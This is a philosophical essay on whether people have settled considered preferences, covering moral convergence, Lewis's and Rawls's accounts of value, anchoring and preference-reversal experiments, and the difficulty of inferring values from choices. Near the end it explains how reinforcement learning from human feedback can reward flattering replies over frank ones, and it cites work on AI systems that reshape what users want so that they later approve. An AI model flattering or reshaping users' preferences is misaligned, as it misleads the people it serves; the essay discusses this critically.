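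Smith's other argument for requiring convergence is that reasons would otherwise be arbitrary, since they would depend on the desires a person happened to start with. Sobel replies that some reasons are arbitrary in this way. A person who prefers chocolate to vanilla has a reason to choose chocolate, even though she could have preferred vanilla without being irrational. On Smith's view, if she found out that another fully rational agent had different desires, she would have no reason to choose the flavour she likes, or even to avoid pain. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously.

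Smith appeals to history on the separate question of whether rational people *would* converge. Moral arguments tend to produce agreement, and they have helped end some disputes that once looked permanent. He thinks the best explanation is that people have been discovering moral truths that were far from obvious.

But people also come to agree for worse reasons. Sobel points out that many of the moral arguments that succeeded in the past relied on false claims or bad logic, were aimed at people in no position to object, or persuaded an audience that already shared most of the speaker's outlook. Many also relied on religious authority. The historical cases would support Smith only if very different cultures came to agree because of facts and good reasoning.

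Even a good record of agreement among human beings would not establish Smith's claim, which covers all possible rational agents. If agreement among actual people were enough, Sobel remarks, we could "make ourselves right by killing dissenters". This reply is decisive against Smith's thesis, but not against a more modest one that seeks a standard only for creatures with roughly human needs. Some moral disputes have depended on factual mistakes, such as false beliefs about what women or enslaved people were capable of, and correcting these did bring people closer together. This gives the modest thesis some support, since it is evidence that information reduces disagreement, though not that it removes it.

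### Deriving shared ends from agency

Other arguments for agreement don't depend on history. They start from what anyone must accept in order to reason or act at all.

In his part of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Smith compares concern for others with taking the means to one's ends. Someone who thinks it desirable to catch a train, and knows she must leave now to catch it, is irrational if she sees nothing desirable in leaving now. Smith suggests that a principle of limited altruism might work in the same way. If someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable, other things being equal. On this view, a person who knew the facts and remained indifferent would be reasoning badly.

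Smith says that he is giving only the form an answer would take, and he allows that there may be no valid principle of this kind. The comparison isn't close, because the woman who sits still is failing to serve a goal she has, whereas a man who ignores a stranger's pain may be serving all his goals well. Smith quotes Simon Blackburn, who calls a proof that nasty people are unreasonable "the holy grail of moral philosophy".

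In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard tries to supply what is missing. In outline, Korsgaard argues that a person who acts for a reason must think her end worth pursuing. The end matters because she has chosen it, so she has to value her own capacity to choose ends. Everyone else has the same capacity, so she has to value it in them too, and cannot treat their ends as if they didn't matter.

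The last step is hard, since a person could value her own capacity because it is hers, as she values her own passport more than a stranger's. Korsgaard answers that reasons are not private possessions. Her earlier paper, *The Reasons We Can Share* (Korsgaard, 1993), argues against the distinction between values that hold only for one agent and values that hold for everyone. In the 1996 book, she imagines a man tormenting a stranger, who asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. She thinks that if the tormentor understands the question, he can't hear it as mere noise and has to admit that the stranger's objection gives him some reason to stop.

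But a person can understand someone else's reason without sharing it. A chess player can see why her opponent wants to take her queen, and she uses this understanding to stop him. The tormentor may understand the stranger in the same way.

David Enoch raises a more general objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose Korsgaard had shown that nobody counts as an agent without valuing other people. Someone could still ask why he should care about being an agent, rather than something very similar that chooses and acts but doesn't value other people. Korsgaard can reply that nobody can opt out of agency. Enoch answers that a person forced to play chess may still have no reason to try to win.

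### The coherent Caligula

Gibbard described a similar and well-known tormentor, a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose aim in life is to make other people suffer, and whose beliefs and desires are perfectly coherent. Sharon Street discusses him in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Telling this Caligula how much torture hurts will not reform him, because the pain is what he likes about it, and more vivid information would only make him better at torturing people.

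Street accepts that such a man would have good reason to torture people. In her view, a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values and the facts, and nothing in this Caligula's values favours mercy. She adds that he would be far stranger than any real tyrant. The historical Caligula presumably also wanted friends, safety and admiration, so much advice might have worked on him.

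Street's title refers to another invented eccentric, Parfit's man who cares about his pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would happily book an agonising operation for a Tuesday to avoid a slight pain on a Monday. It is hard to say what he is like when Tuesday comes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, describes one possibility she considers, on which his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the booking. On the other six days he works against the person he will be on Tuesday. If so, he is in conflict with himself and not merely odd, as he first sounded, which is a good reason to distrust quick reactions to such examples.

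Caligula is easier to make coherent, since he can want the same thing every day. Smith could insist that Caligula must be making a mistake, and that nobody has described him in enough detail to rule this out. That is possible, but Smith would then need to say what the mistake is. If he answers that caring about others is part of being rational, he gets agreement by defining the dissenter as irrational. Sobel noted that this move is always available, and that Smith's thesis is interesting because it doesn't rely on this move. Premise 3 therefore seems false as a claim about all possible people. It may be true of actual human beings, but nobody has enough evidence to rely on it.

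### Lewis's theory of value

The American philosopher David Lewis developed a theory that does not need the premise. It appeared in the same 1989 symposium as Smith's. According to the summary of the 1999 reprint, *Dispositional theories of value*, the basic definition is that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. Most of the theory consists of explaining the terms in that definition.

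To *value* something is to desire to desire it. Lewis's example is an addict, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who values sobriety in this sense even while he wants the drug. The trainee lawyer who wishes she enjoyed eighty-hour weeks likewise values those weeks, even if her wish is foolish.

Lewis can answer that valuing a thing doesn't make it a value. It is a value only if we would value it under *ideal conditions*, which are the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing that a human being can achieve. If the lawyer fully imagined her working life, including the cold dinners and the friends who had stopped ringing, she might no longer wish to want it. In that case it was never a value for her, and she was wrong to think it was. Lewis himself says that his theory doesn't make people's opinions about value automatically true.

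The word *we* matters most for relativism. Lewis thinks that people who call something a value make several claims at once and wait to see which hold up. Suppose a woman tells a friend that solitude is a value. She may mean that everyone would value it if they imagined it fully. If the friend has lived alone for a year and felt no wish to want more of it, the woman can retreat to a narrower claim about most people, then people of her temperament, and finally only herself.

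So Lewis accepts that values may be relative. There are values for everyone if everyone's dispositions agree, but if they differ, the same thing may be a value for one group and not for another. He doesn't claim to know how far they differ. He accepts this possibility because he wants facts about value to be ordinary psychological facts, connected with what moves people, and nothing guarantees that human psychology is uniform. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis's own description of his position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

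Lewis is uncomfortable with a further kind of relativity, on which seasickness and petty sleaze (his examples) would have been values if people had been disposed to value them. He can avoid this result by tying the definition of value to the dispositions people *actually* have. Seasickness would then be worthless even in a world where everybody adored it. But the inhabitants of that world could tie the definition to their own dispositions in the same way, and truthfully say "seasickness is a value". Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to making value depend on how people happen to be.

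Anyone who thinks that real values must hold for every possible person will say that Lewis has described something else. Lewis partly agrees. He thinks that, strictly speaking, nothing may deserve the name "value", but that what people would value if they were fully acquainted with it deserves the name well enough for ordinary use. That seems reasonable for solitude but much less satisfying for cruelty, because if values need only hold for "people like me" rather than "everyone", Caligula would have his own values, which could include cruelty.

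### Counting blades of grass

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971/1999, §65), John Rawls describes an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life they would choose with full knowledge and careful deliberation, so he has to say that this man's good consists largely of counting grass.

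Rawls first looks for another explanation. The man may be neurotic and count grass because he learned early in life to fear other people. If so, a better plan might include getting over the fear. Rawls accepts the odd conclusion only if the man enjoys nothing else and no feasible treatment would change him.

With that assumption in place, the case doesn't seem alarming. We may pity the man for missing friendship, but if he finds company dull, pushing him into it would only bore him and take him away from his lawn. He and a neighbour who prefers football can each do what they like without having to agree. Rawls goes further and says it is generally good that people's ideas of their own good differ (§68). An orchestra, for example, needs people who want to play different instruments.

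He denies that this is true of ideas of justice. Suppose the man enjoyed pulling the legs off dogs as much as he enjoys counting grass, and full information left that desire intact. His pleasure would then harm others. Two people with different hobbies can each follow their own plan, but a man who wants to hurt a dog and an owner who wants to protect it cannot both have their way, and one rule has to cover them both.

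The same hobby can be a matter of what suits a person in one case and a moral matter in another. If the grass-counter leaves his small daughter alone by a pond while he finishes a lawn, what suits him no longer settles what he should do. But people who agree about morality can still live different lives. Nolan imagines the director of a food relief programme and an artist who makes uplifting work, who may want to spend their days quite differently without either being a worse person.

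Smith's 1989 paper explains why moral disagreement seems worse than a difference in taste. Someone from Berlin who doesn't want to live in Leningrad makes no mistake, and it would be absurd for a Leningrader to disapprove of him. Smith dislikes people who constantly grin, but he would happily lose this dislike, given a method and a motive. He can't regard his concern for justice that way. When people disapprove of someone who cares nothing for justice, they think that person has gone wrong. If this were only a difference in taste, their disapproval would be as absurd as the Leningrader's.

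This describes the stakes well, but it doesn't show that the cruel man *has* made a mistake. People may want their disapproval to have a kind of support that it lacks.

Losing that support would not make cruelty permissible. Smith discusses Philippa Foot's argument about the word "should". If a man no longer wants to go home, he no longer should catch the noon train. But a cruel man still shouldn't be cruel, even if kindness would serve none of his desires. Foot adds that etiquette works the same way. Someone who answers a formal third-person letter in the first person breaks the rule whether or not he cares about it, and nobody calls him irrational. If morality is like this, Caligula acts wrongly but may have no reason of his own to stop.

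Although Rawls assumes full knowledge when people work out their own good, he looks for agreement about justice by asking which principles they would choose if they did *not* know their own tastes, talents or position in society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thinks they would choose principles that secure basic rights and leave people free to pursue a wide range of conceptions of the good. They would be very unlikely to allow torture, for example, because none of them would know whether he would turn out to be the torturer or the victim.

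In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls also came to treat disagreement about religion and the meaning of life as effectively permanent. He called this "reasonable pluralism" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *John Rawls (1921—2002)*). On this view, people can share fair rules without sharing an idea of the best life, roughly as the grass-counter and the football fan already do.

Caligula knows he is the emperor, so he can still ask why he should care what he would have chosen if he hadn't known who he was. Everyone else has excellent reasons to restrain him, and they don't need his consent. But if Street is right about him, he would see no reason to stop even if they answered every question he asked.

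## Whether people have considered preferences to discover

Locke's reply to relativism and the full-information accounts both assume that people have settled preferences beneath their raw desires and that examination can uncover them. On this view, each person's own good could be definite even if Caligula never agreed with other people, and an advisor who removed all of a woman's mistakes would find out what she really prefers. Many psychologists think instead that people often have no preference on a question until somebody asks it, and then put one together from whatever is in front of them, including the wording of the question. If so, examining a desire may create a preference rather than find one, and a slightly different examination might have created another.

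### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The American psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published an early demonstration in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average return, such as these:

- a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average
- a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average

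The participants said which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Many chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

These answers cannot all express one ranking. Suppose a man would sell the safer bet for $4 and the long shot for $6. His prices imply that he values the long shot more, yet when he can have either, he takes the safer one. The usual explanation is that people naming a price think about money, so they start from the $16 and don't reduce it enough, while people choosing between the bets think more about their chance of winning.

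Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino, which counts against some economists' suspicion that the earlier participants had not taken the task seriously. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result in 1979 but reproduced it. Once someone points out the conflict between the man's price and his choice, he can remove it by changing either, but nothing he has said shows which one was the mistake.

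### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. A random device decided which answer would count, so the students could end up buying something. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better of two wines above the other.

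Shoppers may not know what a keyboard is worth, so the researchers also tested an experience that people could sample first. They played 132 participants a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The participants then named the lowest payment they would accept for screams of various lengths. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for about 60. Both groups demanded more for longer screams, but their prices did not converge over nine rounds of practice.

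In another experiment, participants bid against one another for the chance to be paid to listen to a sound. Bids within each group became more alike, but groups that started from a high number stayed well above those that started from a low one. In a different experiment, everyone saw three starting numbers, 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. By the last sound everyone had seen the same numbers, but those who began with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who began with 90 asked for 63.

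Ariely and colleagues think people make their first valuation somewhat arbitrarily and then keep later ones consistent with it. If they are right, consistency may not show that a preference is settled. A man who has paid £40 for a haircut for twenty years may have a firm view of what a haircut is worth to him, or he may accept that price only because the first barber he went to was expensive.

Researchers dispute the size of the effect. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first scream experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The group that started from 50 cents asked for 29 per cent more than the group that started from 10, compared with 50 per cent more in the original. This difference could have been chance (p = 0.253), and it disappeared when the researchers stopped capping very high answers. In a reply, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming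 in the American Economic Review*, pointed out that nearly half of the Bologna answers were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low starting number to reduce them. They calculated that the results were compatible with no effect, but also with one much larger than the original.

Larger reviews suggest that the effect is real but the early figures were too high. Maniadis's meta-analysis of 53 studies found a moderate effect on what people would pay or accept. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers factual estimates as well as prices, reports a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the starting number is random or people have money at stake. The shopping experiment had both features, so a threefold difference in price is probably not typical.

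### What the experiments leave standing

People can lack an exact price for something and still know that they prefer it to something else. After one of the scream experiments, 90 students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus, having a blood test and dropping an ice cream. Their social security numbers had affected how much they charged to listen to the noise, but had no detectable effect on where they ranked it.

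Lichtenstein and Slovic reversed people's rankings by changing how they asked, but the bets being ranked were almost equally good on average. Someone choosing between losing a hat and losing a hand will give the same answer however you ask. Many of the choices Locke cares about are more like this one. His drunkard, for example, has no doubt that health matters more than wine.

But people also have to decide how much of one good to give up for another, and the problem arises there even when no money is involved. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people in Berkeley to choose between the scream and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade. Participants who had first considered one minute of noise would bear an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would bear 162 seconds. A father deciding how many evenings with his children to give up for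 a promotion may likewise start from the number his colleagues give up.

A hedonist might try to avoid this problem by asking what people enjoy instead of what they prefer. But *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* questions whether people can always tell if an activity is pleasant, even a familiar one. In Mark Twain's novel, Tom gets other boys to pay him for the chance to whitewash a fence, a job he had been dreading. Locke could reply that the boys really did enjoy it, so it was good for them. That seems right about a single afternoon, but people judging their lives as a whole don't have a single feeling to consult. Their verdicts depend on what they are thinking about at the time, so a man may rate his life lower just after someone has asked about his marriage.

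### True preferences without a true self

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished raw from considered preferences in terms many economists still use. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he calls the preferences people show in their behaviour *manifest*, even when they rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. A person's *true* preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi holds that a person's own true preferences are the final test of what is good for them.

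His definition gives an answer only if careful reasoning would lead the person to one. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and said what they would sell it for. The median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. It seems irrational to value a mug twice as highly because one already has it, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

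Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to judge welfare from choices without assuming that a true preference lies behind them. They distinguish between the objects a person can choose and the *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner regards as irrelevant to the person's welfare. If someone chooses one object over another whatever the conditions, the planner counts the chosen object as better for them. If the choice changes with the conditions, the planner does not rank the two objects.

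Suppose one student had both of the median valuations. She would prefer the mug to $2, and $10 to the mug, whether she was choosing or selling, so the method ranks the mug between those sums. But she would keep a mug she owned rather than sell it for $5, and would take the $5 if she were choosing between the money and a mug, so the method does not rank the mug against $5.

This is more honest than inventing a precise value for her, but it may leave a planner with no ranking in the cases where he wanted help. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest discarding choices that people make when they cannot properly attend, process information or carry out their plans. This might exclude the drunkard's choices at the usual hour. It is less clear whether to discard the choices of the Amsterdam office workers who picked next week's snack while hungry. Hunger may have distorted their judgement, or those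 who chose after a good lunch may have forgotten how welcome a Mars bar can be.

The method also depends on somebody deciding which conditions are irrelevant, and a person's choices don't settle that. Ownership, for example, might be a relevant reason to value a mug more, since people become attached to things they own. A consistent choice also doesn't prove that something is good for the chooser. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, would order milk wherever it appeared on the menu, so the planner can say Lonnie is wrong only by counting Lonnie's ignorance as an impairment.

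### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues object to preference purification, their name for recovering the preferences that people would have without their errors. They think it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent knows what it wants, but inattention, weak memory and poor self-control stop it from getting that. Psychologists can describe the shell, but economists assume that the agent exists and has consistent preferences, without explaining how a mind would produce them.

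Some economists might identify the inner agent with slow, reflective thinking, and the shell with fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues answer that reflective thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

Their main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows how much he would enjoy the cake and what the fruit would do for his health. But this knowledge may not settle which is better for him overall, because there is no rule for how much health a given pleasure is worth. If it doesn't, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is nearer the front, as Joe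 does. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit for the cafeteria's manager to discover.

Reflection can also settle a question without showing that the answer was there beforehand. The statistician Leonard Savage once considered two choices devised by Maurice Allais:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
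| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

Savage preferred the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, which contradicted his own theory of rational choice. He then pictured each choice as a lottery with a hundred tickets. In each, 89 tickets give the same result whichever option he takes, so only the other eleven can matter, and those offer the same prizes in both choices. He decided that he preferred the safer option in both, and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues accept that he was entitled to settle the matter this way, but see no reason to think that another way of reasoning would have led him to the same answer. He could have removed the inconsistency just as well by changing his preference in the first choice.

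### Replies to the criticism

Even the critics accept that some mistakes are easy to identify. If energy companies sell the same gas at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff because the price tables confused her has made a mistake, and we can recognise it without imagining an inner agent. The same is true of Lonnie's mistake about milk.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that an economist who relies on structural rationality can explain what purified preferences are without supposing that there is a perfect reasoner inside the person. For example, the economist need only say that Savage's two preferences clashed with principles he accepted. This answers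 the complaint about psychology, but not the complaint that people can often make their attitudes fit together in more than one way.

A better reply is to accept the gaps. Considered happiness can rule out milk for Lonnie and drink for the drunkard even if it does not settle Joe's choice of pudding. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, also denies that sound reasoning must rank every pair of options. The gaps do not bring back the no-error thesis, since Lonnie is still wrong about the milk.

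Another reply is that a preference can be a person's own even if they have only just formed it. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, hold that reflection turns vague values into definite preferences. In one of their two studies, 21 people discussed with a language model what would count as respectful behaviour in a simulated orchard, where characters gathered apples from their own and each other's plots. Across both studies, with 30 people in all, the model predicted participants' judgements 9 to 12 per cent more accurately than a version without the reflective conversation. But participants gave those judgements after the conversation, so the conversation may have helped shape the opinions it was supposed to reveal. That need not be a fault, since people talk to friends before big decisions for much the same purpose, but it matters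 who leads the conversation and what they want from it.

### Acting for someone's "real" self

Isaiah Berlin saw a political danger in this kind of theory. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he describes thinkers who divide a person into a higher, rational self and a lower self full of passing desires. Someone who claims to know what the higher self wants can then ignore what people say they want, and "bully, oppress, torture them in the name, and on behalf, of their 'real' selves".

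Berlin allows that people can be wrong about their own good, and that forcing them may sometimes benefit them. He objects to the further claim that their real selves have already agreed, so they are not really being forced. If a doctor locks a man in his room to stop him drinking, the man may be better off, but he has not chosen to stay in, even if he would choose to if he were wiser.

Considered happiness is a standard for what is good for someone, but it doesn't give anyone permission to impose that good on them. A hotel keeper who knows that milk is bad for Lonnie can tell him so, but that doesn't mean she may pour his glass down the sink. Hausman similarly supports purification as a way of measuring welfare but has doubts about policies that exploit people's weaknesses in order to benefit them. He and Brynn Welch argue that such policies reduce people's control over their own choices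 in a way that rational persuasion does not.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommend such policies in *Nudge* (2008), answer the charge of paternalism by saying that officials and employers should arrange choices so that people end up better off "as judged by themselves". A manager might put fruit at the front of the cafeteria because her customers would approve on reflection. This test resembles Locke's rule that a mistake counts only if the person would have to confess it, and it limits what a planner can claim. An official who made the man bored by opera attend *Tosca* every week would fail the test if the man remained just as bored.

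### When the intervention produces the approval

The test is much weaker if people approve of an intervention because of what it did to them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on AI systems that change what their users want, reviews evidence that people value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected one less. This happens most often when their first preference was weak or uncertain, which is also when moving the fruit is most likely to change what someone takes.

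Suppose one cafeteria puts fruit at the front and another puts cake there. After a year, the customers of each have grown used to what they eat and sincerely say they are glad of the arrangement. Both managers pass the test, so their customers' approval can't show which arrangement was better. A manager who knew this could choose whichever made more money.

The same thing can happen with higher stakes. If a sect isolates a young man from his family and trains him until he is grateful for it, his gratitude shows that the training worked, not that it was good for him. A drug that made people thankful for having taken it would also pass a test of later gratitude, whether or not it was good for them.

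A rule that ignored all approval produced by an intervention would be too strict. A woman whose parents made her practise the piano may be glad of it at thirty only because the practice taught her to love music. Locke's advice to retrain one's palate also depends on people coming to like what they once disliked. Treatment for addiction may work partly by changing what a patient cares about, but few people would dismiss his thanks for that reason.

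One could count approval only if it survives learning how it came about, but some manipulated approval would pass this test. The pianist can learn everything about her parents' methods and still be glad, while a customer who learns that the manager was paid to promote cake may feel cheated. But a sect can also teach its members to approve of their training, and a strong enough drug would leave people thankful even after they learned what it had done to them.

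Asking for consent beforehand avoids this problem. The smoker who tells his wife to hide his cigarettes approves of the plan before it has had any effect on him. But people can't give informed consent to a pleasure they don't yet understand. A seven-year-old who would rather play football is a poor judge of whether she will love the piano. Relying only on earlier approval would also mean going by what a person wanted when they had the least experience.

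People who did not undergo the intervention can sometimes help show whether those who did approve of it only because they underwent it. Suppose an employer enrols half its staff in a pension automatically and leaves the other half to sign up themselves. If at sixty-five the first group are glad, and those in the second group who never signed up wish they had been enrolled, the approval is probably not just an effect of enrolment. In the two cafeterias, each group prefers what it got, so the comparison gives no reason to favour either arrangement.

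The comparison does not settle the case of the servant who has been trained to enjoy serving a cruel master. She is glad of the change, but another servant who still resents him would be horrified to become like her. The first judges by attitudes the training gave her, and the second by attitudes it would take away. A hedonist would judge by the first servant's enjoyment instead, but would then have to do so even if she disapproved of the change.

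## Learning human values from choices and statements

An app that recommends films or an AI assistant that answers questions has to estimate what its users want, usually from what people choose and say. If a person's good depends on considered happiness, this evidence is hard to interpret, because a choice or statement may reflect a craving, a mistake, or a preference that the question created.

### From choices to utilities

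Utility is a number that stands for how much a person values an option. To infer utilities from choices, researchers usually assume that the probability of choosing an option rises with the exponential of its utility:

P(*a*) = e^(*αU*(*a*)) / the sum of e^(*αU*(*b*)) over all the options *b*

The number *α* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If *α* is zero, they choose at random, and if it is large, they almost always choose the best option.

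Suppose a man goes to the tavern nine evenings in ten and stays at home on the tenth. With two options and *α* set to 1, the odds of his going out are e raised to the difference between the two utilities. The odds are 9 to 1, so going out is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to him than staying at home. If *α* were 2, the difference would be 1.1. For any positive *α*, the option he chooses more often has the higher utility, so his evening at home counts as a mistake under this model.

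Now suppose that a craving draws him to the tavern without making the evening worth more to him. The craving adds *c* to the exponent, so the odds become e^(*U*(drink) − *U*(home) + *c*). The difference in utility must then be 2.2 − *c* to match the same behaviour.

| Craving term | Value of drinking compared with staying at home |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 more |
| 2.2 | The same |
| 4 | 1.8 less |

Every row fits the data equally well. Each gives him a 90 per cent chance of going out on any evening, and so a 39 per cent chance of going out on exactly nine evenings out of ten. Watching him for another ten years would not change this if he kept the same habits.

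The rows do predict different behavior if a pill removed the man's craving. If the craving term is 4, he should then go out about one evening in seven, but if it is zero, the pill should change nothing. Someone who thinks the man values drinking can still say that the pill changed his tastes, as Locke said a change of health can end a person's delight in grapes.

Developers use the same rule to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to score replies so that the difference in scores predicts which one people choose. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that score well. If people choose a flattering reply over a frank one nine times in ten, the flattering reply scores 2.2 higher. If the pleasure of being flattered added 4 to the flattering reply's score without making the reply any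 better, the frank reply was better by 1.8, and the developers are training the model to give the worse reply.

### Why more behaviour is not enough

The tavern is a simple case of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes any biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy *π*, which gives the person's action in every situation, and has to find a pair (*p*, *R*) for which *p*(*R*) = *π*.

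For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that behaviour. This holds even if the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

Scientists often face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Applied to the drinker, they would include these:

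- He values nothing, and goes to the tavern out of pure habit.
- He values doing exactly what he does at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- He hates doing exactly what he does at each moment, and always picks what he hates most.

Any explanation that fits his behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. These three explanations are hardly longer than that description. A sensible explanation is longer because it has to include his thirst, his friends, his health and his weakness for whatever is close at hand. It also has an opposite of about the same length. Instead of supposing that he values his health but pursues it badly, one can equally suppose that he values illness and pursues it badly, in a way that leads to the same evenings.

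The argument about simplicity is only partly formal. The length of an explanation depends on the programming language used to write it, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They rely on the judgement that no reasonable language would be like that.

They also ask how badly a system could do if it acted on the wrong reward function. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function on which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose. This is a worst case over every conceivable set of values, including many that no human has ever had, so we can't infer from it how badly a system would do with actual people.

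Nobody seriously believes that the drinker hates everything he does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people rule this out by making *normative assumptions*, assumptions about values or reasoning that behaviour alone can't establish. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share many of these assumptions. One such assumption might be that a person who regrets the same thing every morning probably has a reason for the regret.

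Setting the craving term to zero is also a normative assumption. It comes close to the no-error thesis because it allows only random mistakes. An engineer who uses the simple choice rule because it seems neutral has therefore taken a side on whether people can be wrong about their own good.

### Building the bias into the model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already tried to make such assumptions explicit. They worried that a program could accurately predict the behaviour of people who smoke every day while wishing to quit, and still misidentify what those people value.

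Their program models people who discount the future hyperbolically, like the man whose preference switches at 6:40 p.m. It distinguishes *naive* people, who don't foresee that they will change their minds, from *sophisticated* people, who do. Alice, who is naive, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

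Alice ends up with a doughnut, but her route suggests that she wanted something else. Another branch of the doughnut shop was slightly closer to where she started, so she would have gone there if she had wanted a doughnut all along. The program infers either that her behaviour is very random, or that she is naive and values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

In another example, someone chooses doughnuts on two outings and the café on one. A program that ignored temptation would infer a preference for doughnuts. The program of Evans and his co-authors gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, which is not much above even odds. That figure depends on the program's prior assumptions, and it rises when they make random behaviour less likely.

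The researchers also showed routes like Alice's and Beth's to 120 people and asked them to rate several explanations. People rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. But they had already seen two earlier outings that suggested a preference for the café, which made temptation the obvious explanation. Their agreement with the program shows that it reasons much as people do, which matters if we have only people's shared assumptions to rely on. It doesn't show that the program or the people are right about what would be good for Alice.

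The program also treats the bias towards the near as a distortion. It defines Alice's preferences as the values she would give each meal if she didn't discount for delay. Parfit's Proximus would object that he really does care less about later pleasures, and that the program has replaced his preferences with someone else's.

False beliefs also make it hard to infer what people want from what they choose. If the noodle shop near Beth's route is closed, she may have gone that way to avoid the doughnuts, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) is part of later work on separating people's goals from their beliefs.

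Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases from data, so that nobody had to specify them, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Learning a model of how people plan sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the program could learn only an approximate model, and the approximation reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it. They concluded that systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

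More recent work tries to recover several values at once. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) represents each value as a separate score and each person as a set of weights on those scores. For example, two drivers might agree about which road is safest and which is fastest but choose different roads because one cares more about safety. This suits the variation thesis well. But somebody has to list the relevant values beforehand, and the method assumes that people act mainly on their values, which the drinker doesn't do. The researchers tested it only in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of route choice in Shanghai.

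### Why asking people does not settle it

Asking the drinker whether he wants to go to the tavern doesn't settle what he values, because his answer can depend on when he is asked and who asks. At the usual hour he sincerely says yes, and the next morning he says just as sincerely that he wants to stop. If his doctor asks, he may say what he knows the doctor hopes to hear, that he wants to stop. We can't tell from the words "I want to stop" alone whether he is expressing a passing desire, a considered view or a wish to please.

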